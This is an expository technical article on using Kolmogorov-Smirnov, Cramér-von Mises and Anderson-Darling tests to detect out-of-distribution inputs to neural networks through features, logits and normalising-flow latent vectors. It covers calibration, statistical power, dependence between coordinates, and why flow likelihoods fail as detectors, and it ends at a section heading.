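# Goodness-of-fit tests as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs to neural networks

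## The detection problem and the tests

A goodness-of-fit test is a statistical procedure for judging whether a set of numbers could have come from a stated probability distribution. Engineers use such tests to check, for example, whether component lifetimes follow the distribution a reliability model assumes. More recently, machine-learning researchers have applied them to numbers computed inside a neural network, where they can flag inputs that differ from the network's training data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For a classifier trained on chest X-rays of adults, a child's X-ray and a photograph of a dog are both OOD.

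An ordinary classifier has no built-in way to decline an out-of-distribution input. It spreads a total probability of 1 over the classes in its training data, so a medical classifier given an image of a dog still returns a diagnosis. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, called such failures silent because the prediction is wrong while the stated confidence stays high. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91 per cent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". A working detector would let the system abstain or pass the case to a human expert. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*,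 have this use in mind for high-risk fields such as healthcare.

### The numbers to be tested

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights set in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. A feature is one number in the output of a hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the final output. A hidden layer with 512 units turns every image into 512 features. The value of each feature varies across images from the training distribution, and a test can use the distribution of these values as its reference. Ordinary training does not force this distribution to be a bell curve or any other standard shape.

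Logits are a classifier's raw scores, one per class, before conversion to probabilities. The softmax function usually does this conversion, giving class $k$ the probability $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Because the exponential grows fast, small differences between logits become large differences in probability. With two classes, a logit lead of 3 gives the leading class a probability of about 95 per cent, and a lead of 5 gives it more than 99 per cent. Softmax also discards information, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A test on the logits themselves can still detect such a shift.

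Unlike features and logits, normalising flows have a reference distribution fixed in advance. A flow is a generative model, meaning it is trained to produce new data resembling its training data. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) describes how a flow transforms a vector $u$ of random noise into a data point $x = T(u)$, where $T$ is learned in training. The noise usually consists of $D$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). $T$ must be invertible, and both $T$ and its inverse must be differentiable, so each data point corresponds to exactly one noise vector of the same length. A 32 by 32 colour image, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers, and so does its noise vector.

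For detection the flow runs backwards. The vector $u = T^{-1}(x)$ is the latent vector of the input $x$. If training has succeeded perfectly, the latent vectors of in-distribution inputs follow the standard normal distribution, and those of inputs from any other distribution, taken as a population, do not. "Normalising" refers to this backward direction, and "flow" to the path that samples follow through a series of transformations. Papamakarios and colleagues think "latent" a poor word here, since $x$ determines $u$ completely and nothing stays hidden, but it is in common use. A flow also gives every input a probability density,

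$$p(x) = p(u)\,\lvert \det J_T(u) \rvert^{-1},$$

in which the determinant measures how much $T$ stretches space around $u$. That density, used alone, has proved an unreliable detector.

### From a hypothesis test to an alarm

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, here that the sample comes from a particular reference distribution. The test statistic is a single number computed from the sample, and it is larger when the sample fits the reference distribution less well. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a level chosen beforehand, commonly 0.05. Equivalently, it rejects when the statistic reaches a threshold called the critical value.

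The resulting alarm's false positive rate is the share of in-distribution cases that it flags. Its power is the probability that the test rejects when the data come from a different distribution. Power depends on which distribution that is and on how many numbers the sample contains. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a claim about power means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

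Printed tables of critical values assume that in-distribution data satisfy the null hypothesis exactly, which is rarely true with trained networks. The alternative is to set the threshold using a calibration set of held-out in-distribution data. Suppose the set has 999 inputs and the detector flags any new input whose score exceeds the 50th highest score in the set. If the new input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the top 50 with probability 5 per cent, averaged over possible calibration sets. Setting the threshold this way requires no OOD data. Bomatter and colleagues prove a guarantee of this type for their detector and point out that it holds even if the flow is badly fitted, because a poor fit reduces the test's power but does not change the false positive rate.

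Researchers comparing detectors often want a measure that does not depend on any one threshold. The usual choice is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where the curve plots the share of OOD cases caught against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area has a direct meaning. It is the probability that a random OOD case scores higher than a random in-distribution one,

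$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}}),$$

so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the classifier's highest softmax probability as their score, counting low values as suspicious. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they reached 0.95 against pictures of scenes. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text they managed only 0.61 against text from weblogs, which is much closer to the training data. An AUROC does not fix the power at any particular false positive rate. Two detectors with the same area can differ a good deal at the 5 per cent or 1 per cent where someone would actually run them.

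### Three statistics

All three of the statistics that matter here start from the empirical distribution function. For a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is the share of the sample at or below each value:

$$F_n(x) = \frac{\text{number of } x_i \le x}{n}.$$

Its graph is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1, rising by $1/n$ at each sample point. The reference distribution also has a distribution function, $F_0(x)$, which is the probability of a value at or below $x$ and is usually written $\Phi$ for the standard normal. If the sample comes from the reference, the staircase stays close to the graph of $F_0$, and gets closer as $n$ grows. The statistics differ in how they reduce the gap between the two to one number. Guchenko (2026), in *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics*, gives a definition of each statistic and a formula for the sorted sample $x_{(1)}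 \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap:

$$D_n = \sup_x \lvert F_n(x) - F_0(x) \rvert = \max_i \max\left\{ \tfrac{i}{n} - F_0(x_{(i)}),\; F_0(x_{(i)}) - \tfrac{i-1}{n} \right\}.$$

The second form has two differences because the staircase jumps at each sample point, and the largest gap may be just before a jump or at the top of it.

The Cramér-von Mises statistic uses the whole curve. It averages the squared gap over the reference distribution and multiplies by $n$:

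$$W_n^2 = n \int (F_n(x) - F_0(x))^2 \, dF_0(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ F_0(x_{(i)}) - \frac{i - 0.5}{n} \right]^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

The Anderson-Darling (AD) statistic adds a weight to the same integral:

$$A_n^2 = n \int w(x)\,[F_n(x) - F_0(x)]^2 \, dF_0(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{1}{F_0(x)\,[1 - F_0(x)]},$$

which for a sorted sample becomes

$$A_n^2 = -n - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2i-1}{n} \left[ \ln F_0(x_{(i)}) + \ln\left(1 - F_0(x_{(n+1-i)})\right) \right].$$

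*The Anderson-Darling Statistic* (Stephens, 1979) explains why the test weights the gap between $F_n$ and $F_0$. Far out in either tail, both functions approach 0 or both approach 1, so the gap must be small whatever the sample. Under the null hypothesis, the variance of $F_n(x)$ is $F_0(x)(1-F_0(x))/n$. Dividing the squared gap by this variance measures it relative to its expected fluctuation, which makes gaps in the tails count for more. Most of the calculation is sorting, which takes negligible time compared with running the network.

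For example, the KS test can compare the five numbers −0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.9 with a standard normal reference distribution.

| $i$ | $x_{(i)}$ | $\Phi(x_{(i)})$ | $i/5 - \Phi$ | $\Phi - (i-1)/5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.309 | −0.109 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.579 | −0.179 | **0.379** |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.726 | −0.126 | 0.326 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.864 | −0.064 | 0.264 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.171 |

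The largest entry in the last two columns is 0.379, just below the second number, where the staircase is at 0.2 and the normal curve is at 0.579. With five numbers, the critical value at the 5 per cent level is 0.563, so the test does not reject; the p-value is about 0.37. The AD statistic of the same numbers is 1.22, also well below its critical value of 2.49. Four of the five numbers are positive and their mean is 0.66, but five draws from a standard normal are this lopsided often enough that neither test rejects.

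The example also shows how power depends on sample size. A normal distribution shifted by a whole standard deviation differs from the standard normal by a gap of 0.383 at the widest point. A KS test with five numbers and a threshold of 0.563 will often miss it. With fifty numbers the threshold drops to about 0.19, and the test will almost never miss it. (Some authors, Hwang and Kuriki (2024), in *Integrated empirical measures and generalizations of classical goodness-of-fit statistics*, among them, multiply the KS statistic by the square root of the sample size, so values from different papers are not always on the same scale.)

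The same critical values apply to every continuous reference distribution, because each of the three statistics depends on the sample only through the values $F_0(x)$, which are uniform between 0 and 1 when $x$ comes from $F_0$. As Stephens stresses, this works only when the user has specified the reference completely beforehand. Estimating its mean and variance from the sample under test fits the reference more closely to that sample and makes the statistic smaller. For normality, the AD threshold at the 5 per cent level then falls from 2.49 to 0.752. NIST's *Anderson-Darling Test*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, applies the lower threshold to four sets of 1,000 random numbers. The normal set scores 0.26 and passes, while the double exponential scores 5.8, the lognormal 83 and the Cauchy, which has extremely heavy tails, 289. A network monitor that rescales each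 batch of features by the batch's own mean and standard deviation also needs the lower threshold, and it can no longer detect changes in the mean or standard deviation.

Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed the KS test in the 1930s, beginning with a 1933 paper by Kolmogorov. Theodore Anderson and Donald Darling introduced their statistic in 1952 and followed it with a second paper in 1954.

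The tests so far are one-sample tests, which compare a sample with a formula. For most features no formula exists, so a two-sample test compares the new sample with stored values recorded on in-distribution data. The two-sample KS statistic is the largest gap between the two empirical distribution functions, $\sup_x \lvert F_n(x) - G_m(x) \rvert$, where $F_n$ is computed from the new sample and $G_m$ from the $m$ stored values. Stephens also mentions a two-sample version of AD. The stored values have sampling noise too, so the KS threshold is higher than in the one-sample test. For a batch of 100 values, the 5 per cent threshold is about 0.134 against a formula, 0.142 against 1,000 stored values and 0.19 against 100.

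### What plays the part of the sample

A goodness-of-fit test needs a sample, and there are two different ways to get one from a network. The network's values form a table with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, where a coordinate is a feature, a logit or an entry of a latent vector.

A group test uses the values in one column, which are the values of one coordinate across a batch of inputs. It compares them with that coordinate's distribution on in-distribution data, which need not be Gaussian. The inputs must be independent, such as photographs collected separately rather than consecutive frames of a video. The result applies to the batch as a whole and does not identify which inputs are unusual. Shrinking the batch to a single input does not solve this, because the KS test at the 5 per cent level then only checks whether one number lies in the outermost 2.5 per cent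 of the reference distribution on either side.

Reading along a row gives a single-input test, in which the many coordinates of one input are the sample. This is the form a deployed system would want, since it yields a verdict on each input as it arrives. But the arithmetic is valid only if the coordinates are independent of one another and share a common distribution. Bomatter and colleagues obtain both properties from the noise distribution of a flow. The density of a standard normal vector factorises,

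$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} \varphi(z_i),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of a single standard normal number. One latent vector of length $D$ is therefore the same thing as $D$ independent draws from one bell curve. A single 32-by-32 colour image supplies a sample of 3,072, at which size the KS threshold is a gap of about 0.025.

The features of a classifier are neither identically distributed nor independent. One feature may hover around 0.1 and its neighbour around 4, and features that respond to the same pattern in the image rise and fall together. Rescaling each feature by its own mean and standard deviation on the training data partly fixes the first problem but not the second. Dependence can do severe damage. Suppose 3,072 coordinates each follow the standard normal distribution perfectly but come in groups of eight identical copies. Their empirical distribution then strays from the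 normal distribution as much as that of 384 independent numbers would. With the threshold for 3,072 independent coordinates, the KS test would flag about 97 per cent of in-distribution inputs. A calibration set would bring the false positive rate back to 5 per cent by raising the threshold to about 0.07, but the test would then miss most departures with gaps between 0.025 and 0.07, which it would have detected with 3,072 independent coordinates.

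## Which departures each test can see

Given enough data, the KS, Cramér-von Mises and AD tests will all reject any wrong distribution. How much data each one needs depends on where the two distributions differ. A batch of inputs or a latent vector has a fixed size, so the location of the difference often determines whether a test detects it.

### Centre and tails

$F_n(x)$ varies by chance much more in the centre of the distribution than in the tails. For a standard normal reference, the standard deviation of $F_n(x)$, $\sqrt{F_0(x)(1-F_0(x))/n}$, is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ at the centre, $0.149/\sqrt{n}$ at $x=2$ and $0.037/\sqrt{n}$ at $x=3$.

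The KS test applies the same threshold to the gap at every $x$. For large samples, the threshold at the 5 per cent level is $1.358/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2.7 standard deviations of the gap at the centre, 9 at $x=2$ and 37 at $x=3$. A gap in the tail can therefore be far larger than chance would produce and still fall short of the threshold. If part of a 3,072-number sample moves from the bulk into the far upper tail, the gap just below those numbers equals the share that moved. It reaches the threshold only when about 75 numbers have moved, and this count is almost the same whether they move to +4 or to +400.

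AD's weight, $1/[F_0(1-F_0)]$, makes it much more sensitive than KS to tails that are too heavy, but only slightly more sensitive to tails that are too light. Suppose the reference distribution has a small probability $q$ beyond some point. If the sample has an excess share $\varepsilon$ beyond that point, the weighted squared gap is about $\varepsilon^2/q$, which grows without limit as $q$ shrinks. If the sample has nothing there, the gap is $q$ and the weighted square is about $q^2/q = q$, which approaches zero as $q$ shrinks.

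### Three departures from the standard normal

Replacing $F_n$ with the true distribution of the new data removes sampling noise from each statistic, leaving only the part due to misfit. Three cases show how differently the tests respond.

In the first, the mean of every number shifts by 0.5. The gap is widest halfway between the two means, at $x = 0.25$, where it is $\Phi(0.25) - \Phi(-0.25) \approx 0.197$. This gap equals the KS threshold when $n = (1.358/0.197)^2 \approx 47$. In a group test, this corresponds to a batch of 47 inputs in which one feature has shifted by half a standard deviation. The test's power at this sample size is well above one half, because sampling noise tends to widen the largest gap. Guchenko simulated a comparable case with ten numbers and a mean shift of 1.1. The gap was 0.418, close to the exact critical value of 0.409, and the KS test rejected 85 per cent of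 the time.

In the second case the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises to 1.2. The two distribution functions now cross at the centre, where KS is relatively most sensitive. They are furthest apart where the two densities are equal, at

$$x = \pm\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 1.2}{1 - 1/1.44}} = \pm 1.09,$$

and the gap there is $\Phi(1.09) - \Phi(0.91)$, or about 0.044. The KS threshold comes down to that level at an $n$ of about 950, twenty times the number needed for the shift.

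The third case is a latent vector of 3,072 coordinates in which 1 per cent, about 31 coordinates, sit at +6 while the rest are standard normal. The gap rises slowly to 0.01 just below +6. Multiplied by $\sqrt{3072} = 55.4$, it gives a scaled KS statistic of about 0.55, far below 1.358. For AD, the misfit adds

$$3072 \times 0.01^2 \int_0^{\Phi(6)} \frac{u}{1-u}\,du = 0.307 \times \left[-\ln(1-\Phi(6)) - \Phi(6)\right] \approx 0.307 \times 19.7 \approx 6.1,$$

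against a 5 per cent critical value of 2.49. The logarithm accounts for most of this. A standard normal number exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, and the logarithm of one billion is 20.7. The same 31 coordinates would add only 1.7 at +3 but 16 at +10, and the KS statistic would stay at 0.55 throughout.

| Departure from $N(0,1)$ | $n$ | KS, scaled by $\sqrt{n}$ | Added to Cramér-von Mises | Added to AD |
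|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5 | 47 | 1.35 | 1.04 | 5.6 |
| Standard deviation 1.2 | 950 | 1.36 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| 1 per cent of coordinates at +6 | 3,072 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 6.1 |
| *5 per cent critical value* | | *1.358* | *0.461* | *2.49* |

The Cramér-von Mises statistic, which has no tail weighting, behaves much like KS in the third row. (Sampling noise comes on top of these figures. Under the null hypothesis it gives AD an average of 1 and Cramér-von Mises an average of 1/6.)

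The logarithm can also make the AD statistic infinite through rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, $\Phi(x)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $x$ passes about 5.4, so a single coordinate at +6 makes $\ln(1-\Phi(x))$ minus infinity. Computing the upper tail probability directly, instead of subtracting $\Phi(x)$ from 1, avoids this.

AD can still miss an individual outlier. One coordinate at +20, which a standard normal distribution would in practice never produce, adds only about 0.07 to the statistic of a vector this long. Checking the largest coordinate would detect it.

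A simple summary can also detect some departures better than all three tests. The squared length of a standard normal vector, the sum of its squared coordinates, averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78. With 1 per cent of the coordinates at +6 it averages about 4,147, nearly 14 standard deviations too high, so it reveals the third case more clearly than AD does. In the second case, with 100 numbers and a standard deviation of 1.2, a one-sided test on the sum of squares has a power of about 83 per cent, while Guchenko measured 35 per cent for AD and 15 per cent for KS. But a vector made of equal numbers of +1s and −1s has a squared length of exactly 3,072 and a mean of 0, so neither summary would flag it, while its KS gap is 0.34, fourteen times the threshold. The reason to use a goodness-of-fit test is to catch departures of this sort, which nobody has thought of in advance.

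### When the mean and variance come from the sample

All of this assumes a reference distribution fixed beforehand. Many software routines for testing normality instead standardize the sample using its own mean and standard deviation, $z_i = (x_i - \bar{x})/s$, and compare the results with the standard normal. Replacing every $x_i$ by $a + bx_i$, with $b$ positive, leaves each $z_i$ unchanged, so a normal sample with the wrong mean or standard deviation gives the same $z_i$ as one with the right values. The test therefore flags the first two departures above only at its false positive rate of 5 per cent, whatever the sample size.

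KS, like AD, then needs lower critical values. Hubert Lilliefors published the adjusted procedure, now called the Lilliefors test, in 1967. Its 5 per cent threshold in large samples is about $0.89/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1.358/\sqrt{n}$. Standardising the sample but keeping the old threshold reduces the false positive rate to far below 1 per cent and removes most of the test's power.

AD's lower threshold of about 0.75 applies to large samples, and small ones need a further correction. *Normality Testing with Neural Networks* (Simić, 2020) gives the usual correction, which multiplies the statistic by $1 + 0.75/n + 2.25/n^2$. The factor is 1.10 for ten numbers and practically 1 for a few thousand. When the reference is fully specified, the correction is hardly necessary, because the critical values are close to their large-sample limits from $n = 5$ upward (*Min-max approach for comparison of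 univariate normality tests*).

Estimation can, however, make a test better at detecting changes of shape. In the third case, the 31 outlying coordinates raise the vector's standard deviation to about 1.16. Dividing by 1.16 shrinks the standard deviation of the other 99 per cent of the coordinates to 0.86, which moves the misfit from the tail into the bulk, where KS can detect it. The largest gap grows from 0.01 to 0.042. Multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, the new gap is 2.3, well over the Lilliefors threshold of 0.89, so KS detects a departure that it missed with a fixed reference.

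The choice of standardizing constants depends on which changes the detector should flag. Constants computed from the training data keep the test sensitive to shifts and changes in spread. If the training set is much larger than the sample, the thresholds for a fixed reference distribution are still a good approximation. Constants computed from each new sample remove that sensitivity, so the test detects only changes in shape.

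### Published power comparisons

Guchenko's simulations used a fixed standard normal reference distribution and a 5 per cent significance level. The table gives the percentage of samples that each test rejected.

| True distribution | KS, $n=50$ | AD, $n=50$ | KS, $n=100$ | AD, $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.2 | 23 | 28 | 41 | 49 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.2 | 11 | 21 | 15 | 35 |
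| Normal, standard deviation 0.8 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 23 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 6 | 20 | 7 | 31 |
| Uniform, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 16 | 15 | 26 | 29 |
| Skewed (gamma), mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 22 |

AD has a large advantage in the second and fourth rows, where the tails are too heavy. The t distribution in the fourth row also has a standard deviation of 1.29, which helps. The advantage was even larger for the Cauchy distribution, where AD rejected 81 per cent of samples of ten numbers and KS rejected 13 per cent. The two tests are about equal against the uniform and the skewed distribution.

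A test can reject data that are too narrow less often than data that match the reference. With ten numbers and a standard deviation of 0.5, AD rejected 1 per cent of samples, below its false positive rate of 5 per cent, and KS rejected 5 per cent. Numbers crowded around the centre fluctuate less than the reference allows for, and with only ten numbers the misfit is too small to offset this. The problem shrinks as the sample grows.

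Light tails are also the subject of the least favourable results for the three tests. Shim (2025), in *When Normality Tests Detect Equilibrium Distributions of Finite N-Body Systems*, took his alternatives from physics. The velocities in a gas of $N$ particles follow a normal distribution only in the limit of large $N$. For small $N$ the total energy sets a maximum speed, so the tails end abruptly. With $N=20$ the distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and stops at ±4.47, and its largest gap from the normal curve is only about 0.007. Shim drew 100 samples at each sample size and counted the rejections:

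| $n$ | KS | AD | Cramér-von Mises | Jarque-Bera | Shapiro-Wilk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 14 | 13 | 6 | 84 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 31 | 48 | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 91 | 73 | 100 | 100 |

With 3,000 numbers, AD has no advantage over KS, since a one-point difference in 100 runs is noise. This fits the asymmetry in AD's weighting, because values missing from the tails add almost nothing to the integral. AD does better than KS only with 10,000 numbers or more.

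Of the other two tests in the table, the Jarque-Bera test combines the sample's skewness $S$ (its asymmetry) and kurtosis $K$ (a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for a normal distribution) in the statistic $n\left[S^2/6 + (K-3)^2/24\right]$. Shim's distribution has a kurtosis of $3 - 6/(N+2)$, or 2.73 for $N=20$, and the sample kurtosis of $n$ normal numbers fluctuates by about $\sqrt{24/n}$. From these, Shim derives a rule of thumb that the test needs roughly 3,400 numbers to reach 90 per cent power, which agrees well with the simulations. The Shapiro-Wilk test sorts the sample and compares it with the average values of a sorted normal sample. Its statistic is close to 1 when the relation between the two is nearly linear.

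Part of the difference comes from how Shim set up the comparison. He tested KS, AD and Cramér-von Mises against a fixed Gaussian, so some of their power went to detecting shifts and changes of spread that were not there. Jarque-Bera and Shapiro-Wilk do not depend on the mean or the variance, so all their power goes to shape. For the same reason, neither could replace KS or AD in a detector meant to flag shifted or stretched latent vectors. Shapiro-Wilk is also limited by sample size. Simić traces the standard algorithm to a 1995 paper that extended it to samples of up to 5,000. The latent vector of a 32 by 32 colour image fits within that limit, but one from a 256 by 256 image has 196,608 coordinates and does not.

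*Cauchy combination omnibus test for normality* summarises older comparisons, which also found that the best test depends on the kind of departure. Jarque-Bera did best on symmetric distributions with medium to long tails, and AD did best on distributions with two peaks. Another study recommended Shapiro-Wilk for short tails and for many skewed shapes.

*Power Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (Rolke, 2024) is the broadest comparison. A November 2026 revision extends it to 120 goodness-of-fit cases and 100 two-sample cases. Most cases isolate one kind of difference, such as two distributions with different variances but the same mean, skewness and kurtosis. No method did well in every case. In most cases where the best method reached about 80 per cent power, some other method stayed below 30 per cent.

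Two tests by Jin Zhang, which replace the squared gap at each point with a likelihood ratio, had the highest average power for continuous data with a fixed reference. When the parameters had to be estimated, AD and Watson's test, a relative of Cramér-von Mises, performed best. Rolke recommends a small set of tests for each situation, chosen so that at least one comes within 90 per cent of the best power in every case. All of these sets include AD, sometimes as an optional member or as one of several alternatives, but none includes KS, which is probably the best known of these tests.

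Rolke also drew an artificial sample from the reference distribution and ran a two-sample test between it and the data. Even when the artificial sample was five times the size of the data, this test had less power than testing the data directly against the distribution's formula. A flow's reference distribution has a known formula, so there is no reason to compare latent vectors with freshly generated noise.

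### Order

KS, Cramér-von Mises and AD all begin by sorting the sample, which discards the positions of the numbers. Suppose the 3,072 values of a latent vector look like draws from a standard normal distribution, and we rearrange them to rise smoothly from one corner of the image to the other. The vector now has a spatial pattern that independent noise would almost never show, but its KS and AD statistics and its squared length are unchanged. An out-of-distribution image whose latent vector has the right histogram but the wrong spatial structure therefore passes all of these tests, however large the image is. Detecting it requires a test that uses the positions, such as a test of independence between neighbouring coordinates.

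Group tests have a similar weakness because they examine one feature at a time. Suppose two features are each standard normal and have a correlation of 0.9 on the training data. If the correlation changes to −0.9 on new data but each feature's distribution stays the same, each KS test has only its usual 5 per cent chance of rejecting. The order of the inputs within the batch also has no effect on the results.

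### Dependence

The tabulated p-values are reliable only for independent numbers. *Assessing the robustness of normality tests under varying skewness and kurtosis* found false positive rates of 4.5 to 5.6 per cent for AD in simulations with independent normal samples of 20 to 100 numbers.

Dependence breaks the calculation because the variance of $F_n(x)$ is no longer $F_0(1-F_0)/n$. It gains a covariance term for every pair of coordinates, and a vector of 3,072 has 4.7 million pairs. Suppose each coordinate is exactly standard normal and every pair has a correlation $\rho$. At the centre the variance becomes

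$$\operatorname{Var} F_n(0) = \frac{1}{4n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, a correlation too small to see in a scatter plot of any two coordinates, the second term is about twenty times the first. The typical gap at the centre grows from 0.009 to 0.041, while the KS threshold stays at 0.0245. The test therefore rejects more than half of in-distribution vectors, even though every coordinate has the right distribution.

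In this example the dependence is a small random shift common to the whole vector, and subtracting the vector's own mean would remove it. Local dependence, where neighbouring values rise and fall together, is harder to remove. Kim, Genton and colleagues (2023), in *A Neural Network-Based Approach to Normality Testing for Dependent Data*, simulated Gaussian fields on a 60 by 60 grid, whose 3,600 values are about as many as in the latent vector of a small image. They varied the distance over which the values stay correlated, from zero to about 0.7 of the grid's side. The false positive rates of Shapiro-Wilk, Lilliefors, AD and Jarque-Bera all rose with that distance, even though the last three estimate the mean and variance from the sample and Shapiro-Wilk does not depend on them.

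Kim and colleagues addressed this by simulating Gaussian fields with 30 different correlation distances and making the rejection threshold a function of that distance. A small neural network combined the four test statistics with the sample's skewness and kurtosis, and its false positive rate stayed close to 5 per cent throughout. But the rate was far from 5 per cent when the simulated fields had the wrong smoothness. A calibration set of real in-distribution inputs avoids that risk because it contains the dependence the network actually produces, so no model of that dependence is needed.

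### Large samples

Since the KS threshold shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, any fixed misfit will exceed it once $n$ is large enough. With 3,072 coordinates the threshold corresponds to a shift of the mean by 0.06 standard deviations, and with 196,608 to a shift of 0.008. In the results for Shim's gas, a distribution within 0.007 of the normal curve passes the KS test 86 times in 100 at 3,000 numbers and once in 100 at 50,000. *Normality Tests for Statistical Analysis*, a guide for non-statisticians, warns that large samples give significant results even for small deviations from normality and that small samples mostly pass.

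No trained flow fits its training distribution perfectly, so with enough coordinates the test can reject in-distribution images too. Suppose the latent coordinates of ordinary in-distribution images have a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1. The largest gap between their distribution function and the standard normal's is then 0.012. At 3,072 coordinates this is half the KS threshold, and most images pass. At 196,608 coordinates the scaled statistic is about 5.2 and the p-value is of the order of $10^{-24}$, so the test rejects every in-distribution image. An OOD image with a standard deviation of 1.10 would get an even smaller p-value, but at the 5 per cent level the test rejects both kinds of image and so doesn't distinguish them.

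The statistic itself still separates the two images. If all in-distribution images share the same misfit, their KS statistics cluster around 5.2, and the OOD image stands out at about 10. With a threshold taken from a calibration set, the test compares the new image with in-distribution images rather than with an exact Gaussian. How well this works depends on how much the misfit varies among in-distribution images, and that variation does not shrink as the images get larger.

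## What a rejection says about an input

When a test rejects, the numbers from the network fit their reference distribution badly, but this does not necessarily mean that the input is out-of-distribution. Most of the theory on the connection between the two concerns normalising flows. Researchers turned to the latent vectors of flows after a simpler detector, the flow's own density, had failed.

### Why likelihood failed

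A flow gives every input a density $p(x)$, which machine-learning papers usually call its likelihood. The obvious detector, which flags inputs with low density, can fail badly. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) describe a Glow model, a leading flow at the time, trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. It gave higher densities to SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View, than to CIFAR-10 itself. Similarly, a Glow trained on small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) gave higher densities to handwritten digits (MNIST).

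Newer flows have the same fault. Bomatter and colleagues trained a more recent type of flow on CIFAR-10 and treated low density as a sign that an input was out-of-distribution. The AUROC against images of house numbers was 0.105, so the house number had the higher density in about nine out of ten comparisons with a CIFAR-10 image. A flow trained on house numbers reached an AUROC of 0.980 against CIFAR-10.

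The direction of the error depends on how plain the images are. Smooth, simple images tend to get higher densities than textured ones, whatever they show. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the densities just by adjusting contrast. When they doubled the contrast of the house-number images, the densities matched those of CIFAR-10.

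The failure was especially puzzling because samples from the CIFAR-10 flow never look like house numbers, even though the flow gives house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

### The typical set

Density is probability per unit of volume. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the region of highest density can have so little volume that it contains almost no probability.

For example, the density of a standard normal distribution with $D = 3072$ coordinates is greatest at the origin, but nearly all draws have a length within 2 of $\sqrt{D} \approx 55.4$. Draws near the origin practically never occur, even though the density there is $e^{1536}$, or about $10^{667}$, times the density at that radius. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample resembles it.

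The typical set is the region where the samples do fall. Its definition uses the entropy $H$, which is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution. An input belongs to the typical set if its own $-\log p(x)$ is within some small $\epsilon$ of $H$. For the standard normal this condition becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lvert\, \lVert z \rVert^2 - D \,\bigr\rvert \le \epsilon,$$

which describes a thin shell at radius $\sqrt{D}$.

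Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into the typicality test. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon = \left\lvert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right\rvert,$$

so densities that are too high count against a batch as much as densities that are too low. They estimated $H$ from the training images and set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of size $M$ from held-out images. With $M = 1$ it becomes a single-input test, which in the experiments of Bomatter and colleagues did well above chance against house numbers and below chance against celebrity faces.

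The test still depends on the density alone, and it fails when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs have similar densities. Nalisnick and colleagues found such a case in a Glow model trained on celebrity faces. CIFAR-10 images had almost the same densities as the faces, and their average was even closer to $H$ than that of held-out faces, so no threshold can flag the CIFAR-10 images and pass the faces.

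Measuring the length of the latent vector does not solve the problem either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took the latent vectors of OOD images under a flow trained on clothing images, rescaled each one to $\sqrt{D}$, the typical length of noise vectors, and ran the flow forwards. The decoded images looked much like the originals, so a latent vector of typical length can still decode to an OOD image.

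### The case for testing latent vectors

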